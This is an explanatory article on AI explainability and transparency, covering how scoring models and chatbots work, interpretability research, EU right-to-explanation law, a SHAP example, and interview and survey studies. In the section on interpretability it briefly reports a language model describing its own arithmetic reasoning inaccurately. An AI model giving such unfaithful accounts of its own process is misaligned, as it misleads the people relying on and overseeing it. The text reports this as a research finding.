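# What people know about AI and explainability, and how gaps in that knowledge affect its use

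## How AI systems produce answers and what counts as explaining them

Explainability, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the extent to which someone can get an account of why a system produced an output. Transparency, a related idea, is the disclosure of facts about a system, such as its existence, purpose, data, tests and makers, whether or not anyone explains individual outputs. Engineers, lawyers, regulators and salespeople often mean different things by these terms. Many people who buy, use or study AI only partly understand how it works. Researchers have started to ask whether such gaps in knowledge cause harm in practice, and how much of the harm comes instead from haste, trade secrecy or bad procedure.

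The parties involved with an AI system are often far removed from one another. A provider develops the system and supplies it to others. A deployer, such as a hospital, employer or city, uses it in its own work. An affected person is someone the system helps to make a decision about, such as a job applicant or patient. That person may never have heard of the provider.

### How a predictive model turns inputs into a score

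Much of the AI used in decisions about people takes facts about a case and returns a number. To estimate the risk that an applicant will fail to repay a loan, for example, a bank's developers collect records of past loans, including what the bank knew about each borrower and how the loan ended. They convert these records into features, which are inputs in a fixed format, such as monthly income or the number of missed payments in two years. A training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its predictions closely fit the past outcomes. For a new applicant, the software computes the same features and applies the trained model to them, returning a figure such as 0.70, which means an estimated 70% risk of default.

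To turn the figure into a decision, the bank has to choose a cut-off above which it refuses. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that an AI system usually surrounds the model with business rules, blacklists and guard rails, and may combine several models. So the reason the bank refused an applicant may lie outside the model. The model itself may also be hard to interpret. Anyone can read a short table of points, but a deep neural network passes its inputs through many layers of arithmetic, and the bank can print out every weight without finding the reason for a refusal.

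### How a language model writes, and what changes when it searches

A large language model (LLM), the kind of model inside a chatbot, is also a predictive model, but it predicts text. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) describes the unit of text, the token, as in many cases a word but sometimes part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer ends. In an invented example, the probabilities after "The capital of Australia is" might be 0.90 for "Canberra" and 0.06 for "Sydney". The answer is right every time if the software always picks the most likely token, but if it picks at random in proportion to the probabilities, which gives more varied prose, about one answer in seventeen names Sydney, in the same confident tone.

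*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains where the probabilities come from. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large body of text and adjust its weights so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. They then fine-tune it on example instructions with good responses, and apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards the sort of output that human raters prefer. Each stage changes the same set of weights, which then stay fixed during ordinary conversations.

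Language models are trained to always guess the next token, so they naturally tend to invent answers. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes a mechanism that limits this in one of them. By default, the mechanism steers the model towards declining to answer, but internal activity tied to familiar names suppresses it. When the researchers artificially triggered this activity for Michael Batkin, a name unfamiliar to the model, its answers quite consistently said that Batkin plays chess. The mechanism can also be wrongly suppressed without intervention, when a name is familiar but the model has no other information about the person.

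A chatbot includes more than its model, and Lin distinguishes three places where its information can be stored. The weights hold a lossy compression of the training data. The context holds everything in the current prompt, including the conversation so far. External stores, such as logs, user profiles and document databases, are outside the model. When a chatbot searches the web, the model produces text that the surrounding software treats as a search command. The software runs the search and adds the results to the context, and the model continues predicting tokens from there.

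The system does look up the page, but it still generates the sentence that the user reads. Even with a link beside it, that sentence may report the page accurately, mix the page's content with patterns from the model's weights, or contain a claim that no page supports.

Lin cites user studies in which people confused generation with search and misunderstood what the different memory layers store. Generation and search are easy to confuse because the screen looks the same for both, but their results differ. On FreshQA, a test of factual questions, adding search results improved the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 32.6 to 49.0%. Whether an AI system can answer questions about last week's events therefore depends on the product and its settings.

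### The trouble with short descriptions

People rely on slogans to explain AI. Lin calls these folk theories, meaning informal explanatory models that guide how people use a technology. Experts hold them too, since "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the sophistication of the person giving it. Lin's taxonomy lists six misconceptions, each of which contains some truth.

| Misconception | What is true in it | What it leaves out |
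|---|---|---|
| An LLM is just autocomplete, or a "stochastic parrot" | Pretraining does consist of next-token prediction | Later training, tools and search change what the whole product can do |
| It gives the average of the internet | Pretraining captures likely continuations | Bland output usually reflects settings and prompts that the product's makers chose |
| It just memorises its training data | Models do reproduce some passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
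| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed and the context has a limit | Products may keep logs and profiles outside the model |
| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral core | Some products do add separate filters | Fine-tuning and RLHF alter the weights that also hold knowledge and skills |
| It thinks like a human, or understands nothing | Models do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill at a task is a separate matter from beliefs, desires and agency |

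The statement that a language model "only predicts the next word" is accurate about how the output is produced, but "only" is misleading. Anthropic's researchers gave Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and found internal activity for the rhyming word "rabbit" before the second line had begun. They had expected the model to write word by word and find a rhyme at the end. When they suppressed the "rabbit" activity, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected the concept "green", it wrote a sensible line ending in "green" that no longer rhymed. TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries* reported the result as evidence against the view that such models are just autocomplete.

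"It looks things up" is also a poor description of how the bare model works. When a model was asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the researchers found separate internal steps for "Dallas is in Texas" and "the capital of Texas is Austin". When they replaced Texas with California in those steps, the answer changed to Sacramento. A model could in principle have stored the whole question with its answer, but then the swap would not have changed the answer.

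These are interventions, so they are better evidence than just watching the model run. But Anthropic concedes that the method captures only a fraction of the computation even on short prompts, and that analysing a few dozen words takes hours of human work. The technical paper, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues' *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), covers a single lightweight model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Evidence that the model plans when writing couplets does not establish how much it plans when answering a tax question.

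Philosophers have not settled on a description either. *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025) argues that a model learns which words follow which, but not concepts or how they map to words, however fluent the dialogue. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager's *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) answers a different sceptical argument, based on rationality, and suggests that if LLMs think at all, they probably do so only by association. Lin asserts that LLMs lack human-like understanding and unified beliefs, but concludes by saying that the article does not try to settle whether they genuinely understand. This is awkward because Lin's taxonomy counts "no understanding at all" as a mistake.

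Lin also looks for the misconceptions in academic publishers' AI policies, with mixed success. SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science (APS) warn that some models give an incomplete picture because their training data stop at a certain date. That warning is fair for a model without search, but poor for a chatbot that searches. Lin also faults the APS for saying that LLMs can produce content that is "linguistically but not scientifically plausible", but that statement is true, whatever theory lies behind it.

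Loose wording in a policy does not necessarily lead to bad decisions. Two medical trials that Lin cites suggest that the procedure for using a model can matter more than what people believe about how it works. In the earlier trial, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored 2 percentage points higher than doctors with conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance, although GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. In a follow-up, the doctor and the AI assessed each case independently, and then the AI wrote a synthesis of the two views. Accuracy was 82–85%, compared with 75% with conventional resources.

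### Four things that go by the name of explainability

The word "explainability" is at least as loose as the slogans, and people write it into contracts and laws.

Some people use "explainability" to mean insight into a model's workings, which is what the Anthropic researchers were after. *Explainability in AI Policies* (Nannini, Balayn and Smith, 2023) defines it roughly this way, as the ability to convey the inner functioning of complex algorithms. Asking an LLM about itself is no substitute for this insight. When researchers asked Claude how it had added 36 and 59, it described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. Inside the model, one path had estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. An LLM's stated reasoning can differ from what determined its answer, and readers easily miss the difference.

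A loan officer has little use for a neural network's internal paths but wants to know why a particular applicant got a score of 0.70. Martens and colleagues define an AI explanation as showing why or how a system got a specific output from a specific input. Another paper on the confusion about explanation starts from a different definition. Many explanation tools are separate algorithms that probe the finished model from outside, and Martens and colleagues note the irony of explaining one complex layer by adding another.

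Transparency in the strict sense means disclosing information about a system, which does not explain any particular output. For example, a city can publish a list of the algorithms it uses, and a provider can publish a model card, a short standard document that describes what a model is for, how its makers built and tested it, and where not to use it. A buyer will want to read the model card, but it won't tell an applicant why the bank refused them.

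That applicant needs an explanation specific enough to dispute, such as one showing that the bank counted a missed payment that never happened. Even a perfectly accurate explanation can fail if the applicant cannot follow it or check anything in it.

A system can offer any one of these without the others, and even professionals confuse them. The people who supply explanations also have their own purposes. Martens and colleagues' reasons for explaining AI include winning acceptance for a system and exposing faulty reasoning so that someone can correct it. An explanation designed to win trust may work poorly for catching errors.

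Nannini and colleagues reviewed AI policy in the EU, the US and the UK from 2018 on, and their appendix lists 32 communications, reports and regulations, as well as technical standards. They found that policy documents often mention explainability without specifying for whom, for what purpose or what kind of explanation, and that most do not clearly define the concept. They give no count, so "often" and "most" are their judgement. The European Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI mentions explainability only once, and the final report of the US National Security Commission on AI includes it only in a list of research areas. Even the term "end-user" is ambiguous, since it can mean the person who operates the system or the person who receives the explanation. The guidance published in 2020 by the UK's data protection regulator and the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute, is a better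 example. It has separate parts for compliance teams, technical teams and management, but none for the people about whom the organisation makes decisions.

Were the drafters just ill-informed? Partly, on Nannini and colleagues' account, but they also blame the lack of agreement among researchers on what a valid explanation is, which no amount of reading would have cured. And some of the vagueness looks like choice. In 2022 a committee of the European Parliament proposed writing an explicit right to an explanation into the EU's AI Act, and the draft that the member states' representatives presented that November did not take it up. Those negotiators had the clearer wording in front of them. (The review ends in February 2023. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 does contain a right to an explanation for some high-risk uses.)

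### What an explanation must contain in EU law

Nannini and colleagues also report the complaint that an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), was too vague on this point. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions, but for years it was unclear what that required. The Court of Justice of the European Union clarified much of this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025).

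An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in the proceedings as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The firm then gave CK information showing that her credit standing was very good, and told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". The Austrian data protection authority ordered the firm to disclose more. The firm claimed trade secrecy and lost in court in 2019, but still disclosed nothing more. The city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that CK had been told enough. When CK challenged that decision, the Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK should get her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value the firm gave her on each factor, and the intervals within which different data counted the same. The expert also wanted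 her to get a list of other scores so that she could check this information.

The judges in Luxembourg ruled that the firm must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to CK's data to reach the result, so that she can understand which of her data it used. The explanation must be concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible, however complex the calculation. Neither a formula alone nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, but a national court could accept a statement of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. If the score that led to the refusal differed from the one CK received, the firm must also explain the difference. If the firm claims that the material contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the competing interests. A national rule that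 normally puts secrecy first is incompatible with the GDPR.

The right covers decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Langenbucher and Bauer explain in *Explaining Credit Scores* that a credit score can itself count as such a decision, even when another company acts on it. They doubt that the ruling helps consumers. If people cannot get the formula, no outside expert can check it or simplify it for them. And if only the scoring firm can work out which changes would have altered the result, it can choose the examples that make it look good. Martens and colleagues give the example of a bank that tells a woman she would have been approved with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a smaller loan, but doesn't tell her that she would also have been approved if she were a man. Langenbucher and Bauer propose that a neutral body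 with access to the model produce the explanations. Palazzo (2025), in *The Right to Explanation of Automated Decisions under the GDPR*, also questions whether such what-if statements suffice, and argues that trade secrecy should justify a refusal only in exceptional cases.

CK was held back mainly by a firm that would not tell her and an enforcement office that did not make it, rather than by a lack of knowledge. She knew that she could ask, and she pursued her request through a regulator and several courts. The score she received plainly contradicted the refusal, which gave her a reason to continue. If the score had been wrong but more plausible, she might have stopped there.

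### A feature attribution, worked through

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have changed the result. Many popular tools instead compute a feature attribution, which assigns each input a share of the responsibility for one output. SHAP and LIME are the best-known methods. SHAP builds on the Shapley value, a game-theory method for dividing a joint result among its contributors. A loan model with two features is enough to show how SHAP works.

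Suppose the model gives a baseline risk of 0.20 for an applicant with neither low income nor missed payments. It gives 0.30 for low income alone, 0.50 for missed payments alone, and 0.70 for both. The applicant in question has both, so the method has to divide a rise of 0.50 between the two features. How much each feature adds depends on which one enters first, so the method tries both orders and averages the results.

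| Order | Low income adds | Missed payments add |
|---|---|---|
| Low income first | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 |
| Missed payments first | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The shares, 0.15 for low income and 0.35 for missed payments, sum to the rise of 0.50. Separately, low income adds 0.10 and missed payments add 0.30, so the remaining 0.10 appears only when they occur together. Nothing in the model assigns that remainder to either feature, and the averaging splits it equally by convention. The shares also depend on the choice of baseline. If the baseline were an applicant who already had missed payments, low income would account for 0.20.

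The shares don't show that the model is accurate or fair. They divide up the model's output, so they would still add up even if the true risk for such applicants were 0.30. Low income may also be a proxy for sex or ethnic origin, and its share would be 0.15 either way. Martens and colleagues make the related point that "why did the system deny me credit" is a different question from "why am I not credit-worthy". The attribution addresses the first question.

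The attribution also does not tell the applicant what to change, because it leaves out the cut-off. If the bank refuses anyone above 0.40, clearing the missed payments would get the loan by lowering the risk to 0.30, while a higher income alone would leave the risk at 0.50 and the loan refused. With a cut-off of 0.60, either change would be enough, and with a cut-off of 0.25, neither would be enough by itself. In all of these cases the attribution is 0.15 for income and 0.35 for missed payments. Missed payments are also in the past, so the applicant may be least able to change the feature with the larger share.

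### From a gap in knowledge to harm

Gaps in knowledge can cause harm in three ways. First, people can use the same word for different things and believe they have agreed. For example, a hospital asks for an "explainable" system, meaning one that gives reasons a doctor can check, and the vendor delivers a chart of feature attributions. Second, people who misunderstand how a system produces answers can rely on it for something it does not do, for example by treating a generated sentence as a fact the system looked up. Third, people who have never heard of the cut-off, the log or the right to an explanation will not ask for them, so nobody has to refuse and there is no record that anything was missing.

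## Interviews with people who build, sell and deploy AI

Researchers can find out whether these gaps exist in practice by asking the people who make and buy AI systems what they know and what they would like to know. They have mostly asked developers and end-users. *Understanding Stakeholders' Perceptions and Needs Across the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Corti and colleagues, 2024) also covers lawyers, risk staff, product managers, designers and customer-service workers. It reports interviews of about 45 minutes each with 71 people in 10 private organisations, all of whom developed or used LLMs.

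The interviewers first asked each person about their daily work and their worries about harm from AI. They then asked what "explainability" and "transparency" brought to mind, how much these mattered and what made them hard to achieve. Participants generally took explainability to be about the model and transparency to cover more, such as training data, code and reports about others in the AI supply chain (the sequence of organisations a model passes through from training to use).

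### What people said they needed to know

These are the main kinds of information that came up, with the share of participants who named each.

| Information | Share |
|---|---|
| Design decisions behind the model | 53% |
| The system's reasons for an output | 47% |
| Basic explanations of LLMs | 24% |
| Limits of the model | 22% |
| How an output depends on the input and any added information | 20% |
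| How the provider handles customer data | 20% |
| How developers evaluated the model | 18% |
| Whether an LLM generated the output | 18% |
| Ways to trace errors and outputs | 9% |
| The model's confidence in each output | 2% |
| Fairness metrics | 2% |

These percentages can't be shares of all 71 people, because one person would be 1.4% and two would be 2.8%, and neither rounds to 2%. Every percentage fits a group of 45, although Balayn and colleagues don't mention such a group. In a group of that size, 24 people would have named design decisions and one would have named fairness metrics.

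Largely the same group published a fuller account a year later. *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain* (Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues, 2025) also reports 71 interviews, apparently the same ones, but counts 12 organisations and analyses the material in terms of trust instead of information needs. Of the 71 participants, 48 worked for two LLM providers, 34 of them for the same one, and only 19 worked for organisations that use the providers' services, such as banks and a pharmaceutical company. The interviews therefore cover the two providers in much more detail than their customers. The group recruited through its own professional network, and three of the five authors list ServiceNow, a business software company, among their affiliations.

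The fuller account makes the 2% figure for fairness metrics look less alarming. A consultant at a provider described customers who hesitated to adopt a human-resources service because it might disadvantage employees who asked about their benefits in a non-standard way. People seem to worry about fairness but don't consider it part of explainability or transparency.

### What they did not know

Several deployers admitted that they were not aware of the harms AI systems can cause, and so could not ask about them. This is the study's most direct evidence that gaps in knowledge keep people from asking questions. It may well understate the problem, since people can only admit to gaps they have noticed. Balayn and colleagues did not follow these deployers to see whether any harm resulted.

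People with technical expertise also had gaps in their knowledge. Some algorithm researchers knew only about algorithmic explanation methods and the debates over open-source AI. Such a researcher may be able to compute a feature attribution for any output but not understand why a colleague in the legal department needs to know who labelled the training data.

A transparent AI system can still produce unfair outputs, although one participant argued that transparency necessarily makes them fair. For example, a lender could publish a scoring formula that penalises everyone from a certain district. Publishing the formula would help only if someone checked it and had the power to get it changed.

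Most participants assumed a meaning for "transparency", "explainability" and "accountability", and distinguished between them only when the interviewer prompted them. In a sales meeting, there may be no one to prompt them. Balayn and colleagues conclude that the confusion can cause people to miscommunicate and to mishandle AI systems. That is plausible, but they don't describe a contract or deployment where it happened.

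The 2025 paper has more specific cases, and not all of them involve too much trust. One customer wrongly distrusted a service because it didn't understand that a filter could stop problems in the model's outputs, and so it probably missed out on a useful tool. An AI researcher described product managers and customers who didn't realise how often the components of a service change, and so didn't revise their trust after an update. Three developers who did understand this distrusted the service continuously, because any update could make it worse.

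### One question, three organisations

Balayn and colleagues use an invented example to show how information needs spread along the supply chain. Organisation B has trained a foundation model, a general model that others adapt. Organisation A builds a product on it, and organisation C buys the product. A researcher at A picks B's model because its training data include the samples most relevant to A's application. A's legal team then has to ask how B collected the data, whether it respected licences and how it treated the workers who labelled the data. C's quality team has to inspect explanations of the product's outputs to judge whether it works well enough.

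The question of what is in the training data and how B got it might go unanswered. The researcher at A has looked at the data, but only to judge its relevance. A researcher who equates transparency with open-source releases may consider a freely downloadable model transparent enough, and never tell the lawyers that its licences are unclear. If the lawyers ask anyway, B may reply that the answer is a business secret.

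C's quality team may notice that the product handles some customers' messages badly. The cause may lie in B's data, but C bought the product from A, which can pass on only what B disclosed. C's staff also won't ask about the data unless they know that training data can cause this kind of fault. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025), an analysis of AI supply chains, adds that dependence on a proprietary upstream model can stop anyone from tracing a fault beyond a single organisation. Few or no standards exist for passing explanations between organisations. When several AI systems produce an output together, it isn't clear whether the explanation should be a set of separate explanations, one for each system.

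A question can also go unanswered when everyone knows about it. A product manager at a provider told Balayn and colleagues that people trust a problem to be "someone else's problem down the line", so they pass it along the chain and nobody deals with it. The researchers put this down to responsibilities that were unclear or that people didn't know about. Only the second is a lack of knowledge, since the first is bad organisation. The chains in their study involved more than five organisations and at least twenty people, so a question could be dropped at many points.

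### What practitioners mean by explainability

Practitioners disagreed about explainability well before chatbots became common. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, interviewed 22 practitioners at 20 companies, who described interpretability largely as people in different jobs coming to understand one another. Model builders had to satisfy domain experts, product managers, auditors and eventual users. Several builders struggled to work out what these people didn't know, a problem two of them called a "curse of knowledge".

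For *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?*, Habiba, Habib and colleagues (2024) asked 14 machine-learning practitioners, most of them in Germany, to define explainability. They sorted the answers into four groups: transparency and trust, understanding decisions, insight into the model, and safety and the reduction of bias. They say only one interviewee defined it in terms of safety and bias, which fits with fairness ranking low in Balayn and colleagues' table. Ten of the 14 had trouble communicating with non-technical people, and there was no standard method for explaining anything to end-users.

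*Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (Dhaini, Müller and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 people from industry and academia who use explanation methods on systems that process text. Seven of them thought "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable. Ten said that explainability concerns a model's output, and ten said that interpretability concerns its inner workings. The academics used the terms less consistently than the practitioners, who had settled on simpler ones. The sample included so few academics that this difference could be due to chance, but it counts against the idea that confusion over the terms comes from inexperience.

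The EU's AI Act requires that users of high-risk systems be able to interpret the outputs appropriately. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, asked eight European experts in law, compliance and technology what explainability means under the Act. The experts said there was no agreed definition, and most thought an explanation has to depend on the audience and setting.

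All four studies found that an explanation that satisfies an engineer may be useless to a customer. One of the European experts said that SHAP and similar tools are too technical for most end-users. Even among the 15 specialists in text processing, 11 said that their methods did not meet their goals. Practitioners disagree mainly about what an explanation is about. Some think it is about a single output, some the whole model, and others whatever makes a customer trust the product.

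Many of the interviewees want a shared definition of explainability, and many also want explanations to vary with the audience. A 2019 definition by Köhl and colleagues could satisfy both wishes, because everyone would use the same definition but specify their own audience, situation and aspect of the system that needs explaining. A buyer who asks only for an "explainable" system hasn't specified any of these.

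These interviews are good evidence of how people use words and why they did not ask for something, which a log of requests would not record, but they don't reliably show how common any view is. The researchers recruited largely through personal contacts, referrals and online searches. In the two studies led by Dhaini, most of the people they approached did not take part. In one, 94 invitations led to 14 expressions of interest, and in the other, 50 led to eight. People who agree to talk about explainability probably care about it more than their colleagues do. Habiba and colleagues also showed participants slides about explainable AI just before the interviews, which may have influenced the definitions participants gave. Balayn and colleagues called their 2024 findings early results. None of these studies measured harm or checked what people said against what they did at work.

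### Asking clinicians and watching them

In *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2026), Sporsem, Finserås and colleagues could compare what people said with what they did. For 18 months they followed a Norwegian team developing an AI system to predict infants' risk of cerebral palsy from three-minute videos. They interviewed the developers and sat in on their meetings, and one researcher spent 73 hours observing clinicians at work.

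The developers first asked the clinicians what kind of explanation they would need to trust the system. The clinicians couldn't say, even when shown mock-ups. So the developers showed them predictions without explanations, always after the clinicians had decided on further treatment, and waited for questions. For the first infant, the system and the clinicians agreed, and there was little to discuss. For the second, the system predicted a risk of 1%, but the clinicians were slightly worried. One clinician, called Hanne in the paper, asked whether she could see what the model had seen in the video.

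The developers then watched three clinicians settle a disagreement about an infant. One of them replayed a ten-second stretch of video until the other two saw the signs she had seen. This gave the developers the idea for a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second window, so that clinicians could replay the parts that had raised the score. With the third infant, they used the graph to find a clenched fist near the end of the video, which can be a sign of cerebral palsy but is usually a coincidence if there are no other signs.

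For the eighth infant, the system predicted a 76% risk of cerebral palsy, but the clinicians had judged the risk to be low. Hanne first wondered what she had missed. She watched the video again and did another assessment of the infant's movements, which went rather badly. The clinicians still saw no clear signs of cerebral palsy, but they decided to monitor the child more closely.

The developers had expected the clinicians to want technical explanations from methods such as SHAP and LIME. They had wanted such explanations themselves, and later admitted that they had projected this wish onto the clinicians. The gap in this case was in the AI specialists' knowledge of how clinicians work.

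The graph has limits as an explanation. It shows when the model's estimate rose, not what made it rise. Hanne felt that she could now compare what she saw with what the model saw, but the model may have been responding to something other than the fist. Nor does the clinicians' trust show that the system was right. With nine infants and three clinicians, the study can't tell whether the graph improved any decision. It does show that people can be unable to describe a need in advance and then recognise it as soon as they have a real case in front of them. (An earlier study, which Sporsem and colleagues cite, rated interviews the most efficient way of finding out what explanations users need, but it compared them only with focus groups and surveys, not with observation.)

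### Why stated needs are a poor basis for legal duties

Balayn and colleagues warn that legal duties of explainability and transparency cannot be defined solely from the needs people say they have. Many kinds of information identified in earlier research came up in none of the interviews, even though the participants made decisions about these matters. People don't ask for information they haven't heard of, so if the law required providers to disclose only what deployers ask for, the deployers who knew least would receive the least information.

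People can also leave out a topic they know about because they don't connect it with transparency or explainability. Participants saw the treatment of data workers and the environmental impact of AI as general concerns, not as matters of transparency. Developers brought up customers' data access rights when they talked about training and evaluating a system, but not when they talked about explainability. Balayn and colleagues therefore advise researchers to study people's information needs without using either word. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), based on 20 interviews between April and November 2025, partly takes this approach by asking people for which of their tasks explanations matter more.

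Researchers often stop when new interviews no longer bring up new themes, and earlier work cited in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* suggests that this often happens after 9 to 17 interviews. By then they may well have heard the range of things that people like their participants say, but more interviews of the same kind would not reveal a need that none of the participants knows about.

People give very different answers when given a list. *Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 250 end-users, 94 AI builders and 56 policymakers about 13 transparency features. All three groups rated every feature as important, with averages between 3.97 and 4.75 out of 5. One feature was an indication of the system's confidence in its output, which only 2% of Balayn and colleagues' participants had thought to mention. When participants picked the three most useful features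 for a low-stakes task, confidence was among the top three in every group, along with sources and explanations.

This supports the view that stated needs understate real ones, but only roughly, since the two studies asked different people different questions. Lists can also overstate needs, because it is easy to call every feature important, and learning that people want all 13 does little to help a lawmaker decide which to require. The three groups in the survey also largely agreed on what transparency is for, but they all chose from the same set of answers, which would hide the differences in meaning that came up in the interviews.

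Another reason for caution, according to Balayn and colleagues, is that meeting every need people state may be undesirable. They leave open who should decide which needs to meet.

### Obstacles that more knowledge would not remove

Some people in these studies knew exactly what information they needed but could not get it, so a course in AI literacy would not help them. A quality assessment team told Balayn and colleagues that it had to know about an LLM's customers and end-users to test the model properly, for example for social biases. The team could not get this information from its position in the supply chain.

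Providers also have reasons to withhold information. Participants said that technical details are hard to report because development moves fast, because disclosure could help attackers and because some details are business secrets. Nine of Habiba and colleagues' 14 practitioners saw a trade-off between explanations and security or privacy. One gave the example of a system that detects car insurance fraud. If the insurer explains in detail why it flagged a claim, fraudsters can learn how to avoid being flagged. That is a good reason to limit what a claimant is told, but a much weaker reason to refuse to show a regulator the details. Providers can also use secrecy as an excuse, and interviews are not much help in telling excuses from real reasons. Two participants in the 2025 paper said that a provider's need for trust, and constraints such as trade secrets, could lead it to give misleading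 signs that its product is trustworthy.

Three of the eight European experts said that companies lack people with the skills to use explanation tools, which is a gap in knowledge. But they also complained that the AI Act does not specify what counts as transparent or interpretable, a problem that companies cannot fix by training their staff. Some expected firms to respond with superficial explanations that satisfy the rules on paper.

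Commercial pressure can keep people from acting on what they know. Thirteen employees of providers told Balayn and colleagues that they distrusted their employer over the lack of ethics in its LLM services but stayed to keep their jobs. An AI governance officer wanted their company to do more than the law required, but accepted that it had to release products quickly or lose customers.

Time pressure can create gaps in knowledge. A provider's customer-service agent described early-access programmes, in which customers try out a service that may still be faulty. In theory someone should first explain all the service's limits to the testers, but the testing sessions leave no time for that, so the provider trusts the customer to do it. Researchers who surveyed those testers might well blame poor AI literacy for their not understanding the system, when the provider knew the limits and had not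 made time to explain them.

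## Surveys and tests of what the public knows

Interviews can reveal a misunderstanding, but measuring how common it is takes a survey of a few thousand people. Surveys about AI measure at least three things: awareness (whether people have heard of AI), self-rated knowledge (how much they think they know, or how confident they feel) and tested knowledge (how well they do on questions with a right answer). The same person can score high on one and low on another.

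### Awareness and confidence

In a February 2026 Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, 96% had heard or read at least a little about AI and 48% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022 (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). The share who had heard of chatbots rose from 72% in August 2024 to 87%. The report, *What do Americans think AI is?*, also says that 96% "know at least a little about AI", but the question covered only how much people had heard or read about it.

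People also think of different things when they hear the term "AI". About three in ten first thought of chatbots, 8% thought of robots or science fiction, and 3% thought of search engines. Two people who both say they distrust AI may therefore mean different technologies.

Only 18% of respondents were extremely or very confident in their ability to use chatbots, but 51% did not use chatbots at all. Among those who did, nearly two in five were extremely or very confident, and about five in six were at least somewhat confident. People can be good at using a chatbot without knowing how it works.

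For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 UK adults in December 2025 about their use of chatbots and trust in them. They first described chatbots to the participants, which avoids some ambiguity. Between 63% and 70% at least somewhat trusted the accuracy of chatbots' information on public services, elections, climate change, health and legal matters, compared with 38% on personal relationships. People trusted chatbots less than experts, web searches, and friends and family on most topics, but more than newspapers, television and social media.

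The sample matched the UK population on age, gender and region, but it came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money. In this sample, 59% had a degree and 93% had used a chatbot, compared with 58% who had used one in a 2026 Ipsos study that Enock and Margetts cite. The trust figures therefore describe people unusually comfortable with technology. They also don't show whether the trust is misplaced, because "somewhat" may be about the right amount of trust in a chatbot that is usually correct.

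### Recognising people who do not exist

People can be wrong about what they know, and a survey can check their answers by asking about something invented. *Are Women Being Left Out of AI?* (2026), from Harvard's Shorenstein Center, surveyed more than 5,000 US adults and asked whether they knew who various AI executives were. Two of the executives, Susan Milner and Craig Dalton, were invented. According to Landymore (2026), in *The Average Man Is Such a BSer About AI*, 53% of men and 40% of women said they knew who these two were.

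Some of the men Landymore calls "chronic bluffers" may have made an honest mistake, since both names are ordinary and can seem familiar. Either way, their answers give reason to doubt other claims of familiarity. In the same survey, 73% of men said they knew who Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was. Suppose that a share *k* of men really knew, and that 53% of the rest would have said yes to any plausible name. Then 0.73 = *k* + 0.53(1 − *k*), which makes *k* about 0.43. For Elon Musk, whom 98% of men said they knew, the same correction gives 96%. This is a rough estimate, since people may not overclaim equally for every name, but it suggests that self-reported familiarity is nearly right for very famous people and badly inflated for others. The Pew questions included no invented item, so their results can't be corrected this way.

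IBTimes UK's *Men More Likely to Bluff About AI Knowledge* (2026) reports that the gap between men and women was much smaller on factual questions than on confidence and name recognition. Using confidence to measure knowledge would therefore have made a small difference between the sexes look large.

People's reports of their own AI use may also be unreliable. Women were more likely than men to tell the Shorenstein Center's researchers that they had never used AI, but records of desktop browsing showed no statistically significant difference in use between the two. The records leave out phones, which could explain part of the discrepancy.

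### What people think a chatbot is doing

The Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults in August 2025 how AI works, and made the data public. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), a blog post that reanalyses the data, finds that most people know what a chatbot is for. Asked what these tools do, 86% chose writing and answering questions with text. Far fewer, 39%, correctly said that AI learns to write by reading huge amounts of text, while 33% thought programmers had written rules and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

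The next question was what the AI is doing when it responds to a prompt.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing which words should come next, from patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human in the background writes | 6% |

The pollsters counted the second answer as correct. Random guessing among four options would give 25%, and the poll's margin of error is 3.2 percentage points, so the public as a whole did about as well as chance. But people weren't choosing at random, or the database answer would not have been so popular. The four shares add up to 100%, so the results include no "don't know" answers. Some of the 45% may have had no real opinion and picked the answer that sounded most like a computer.

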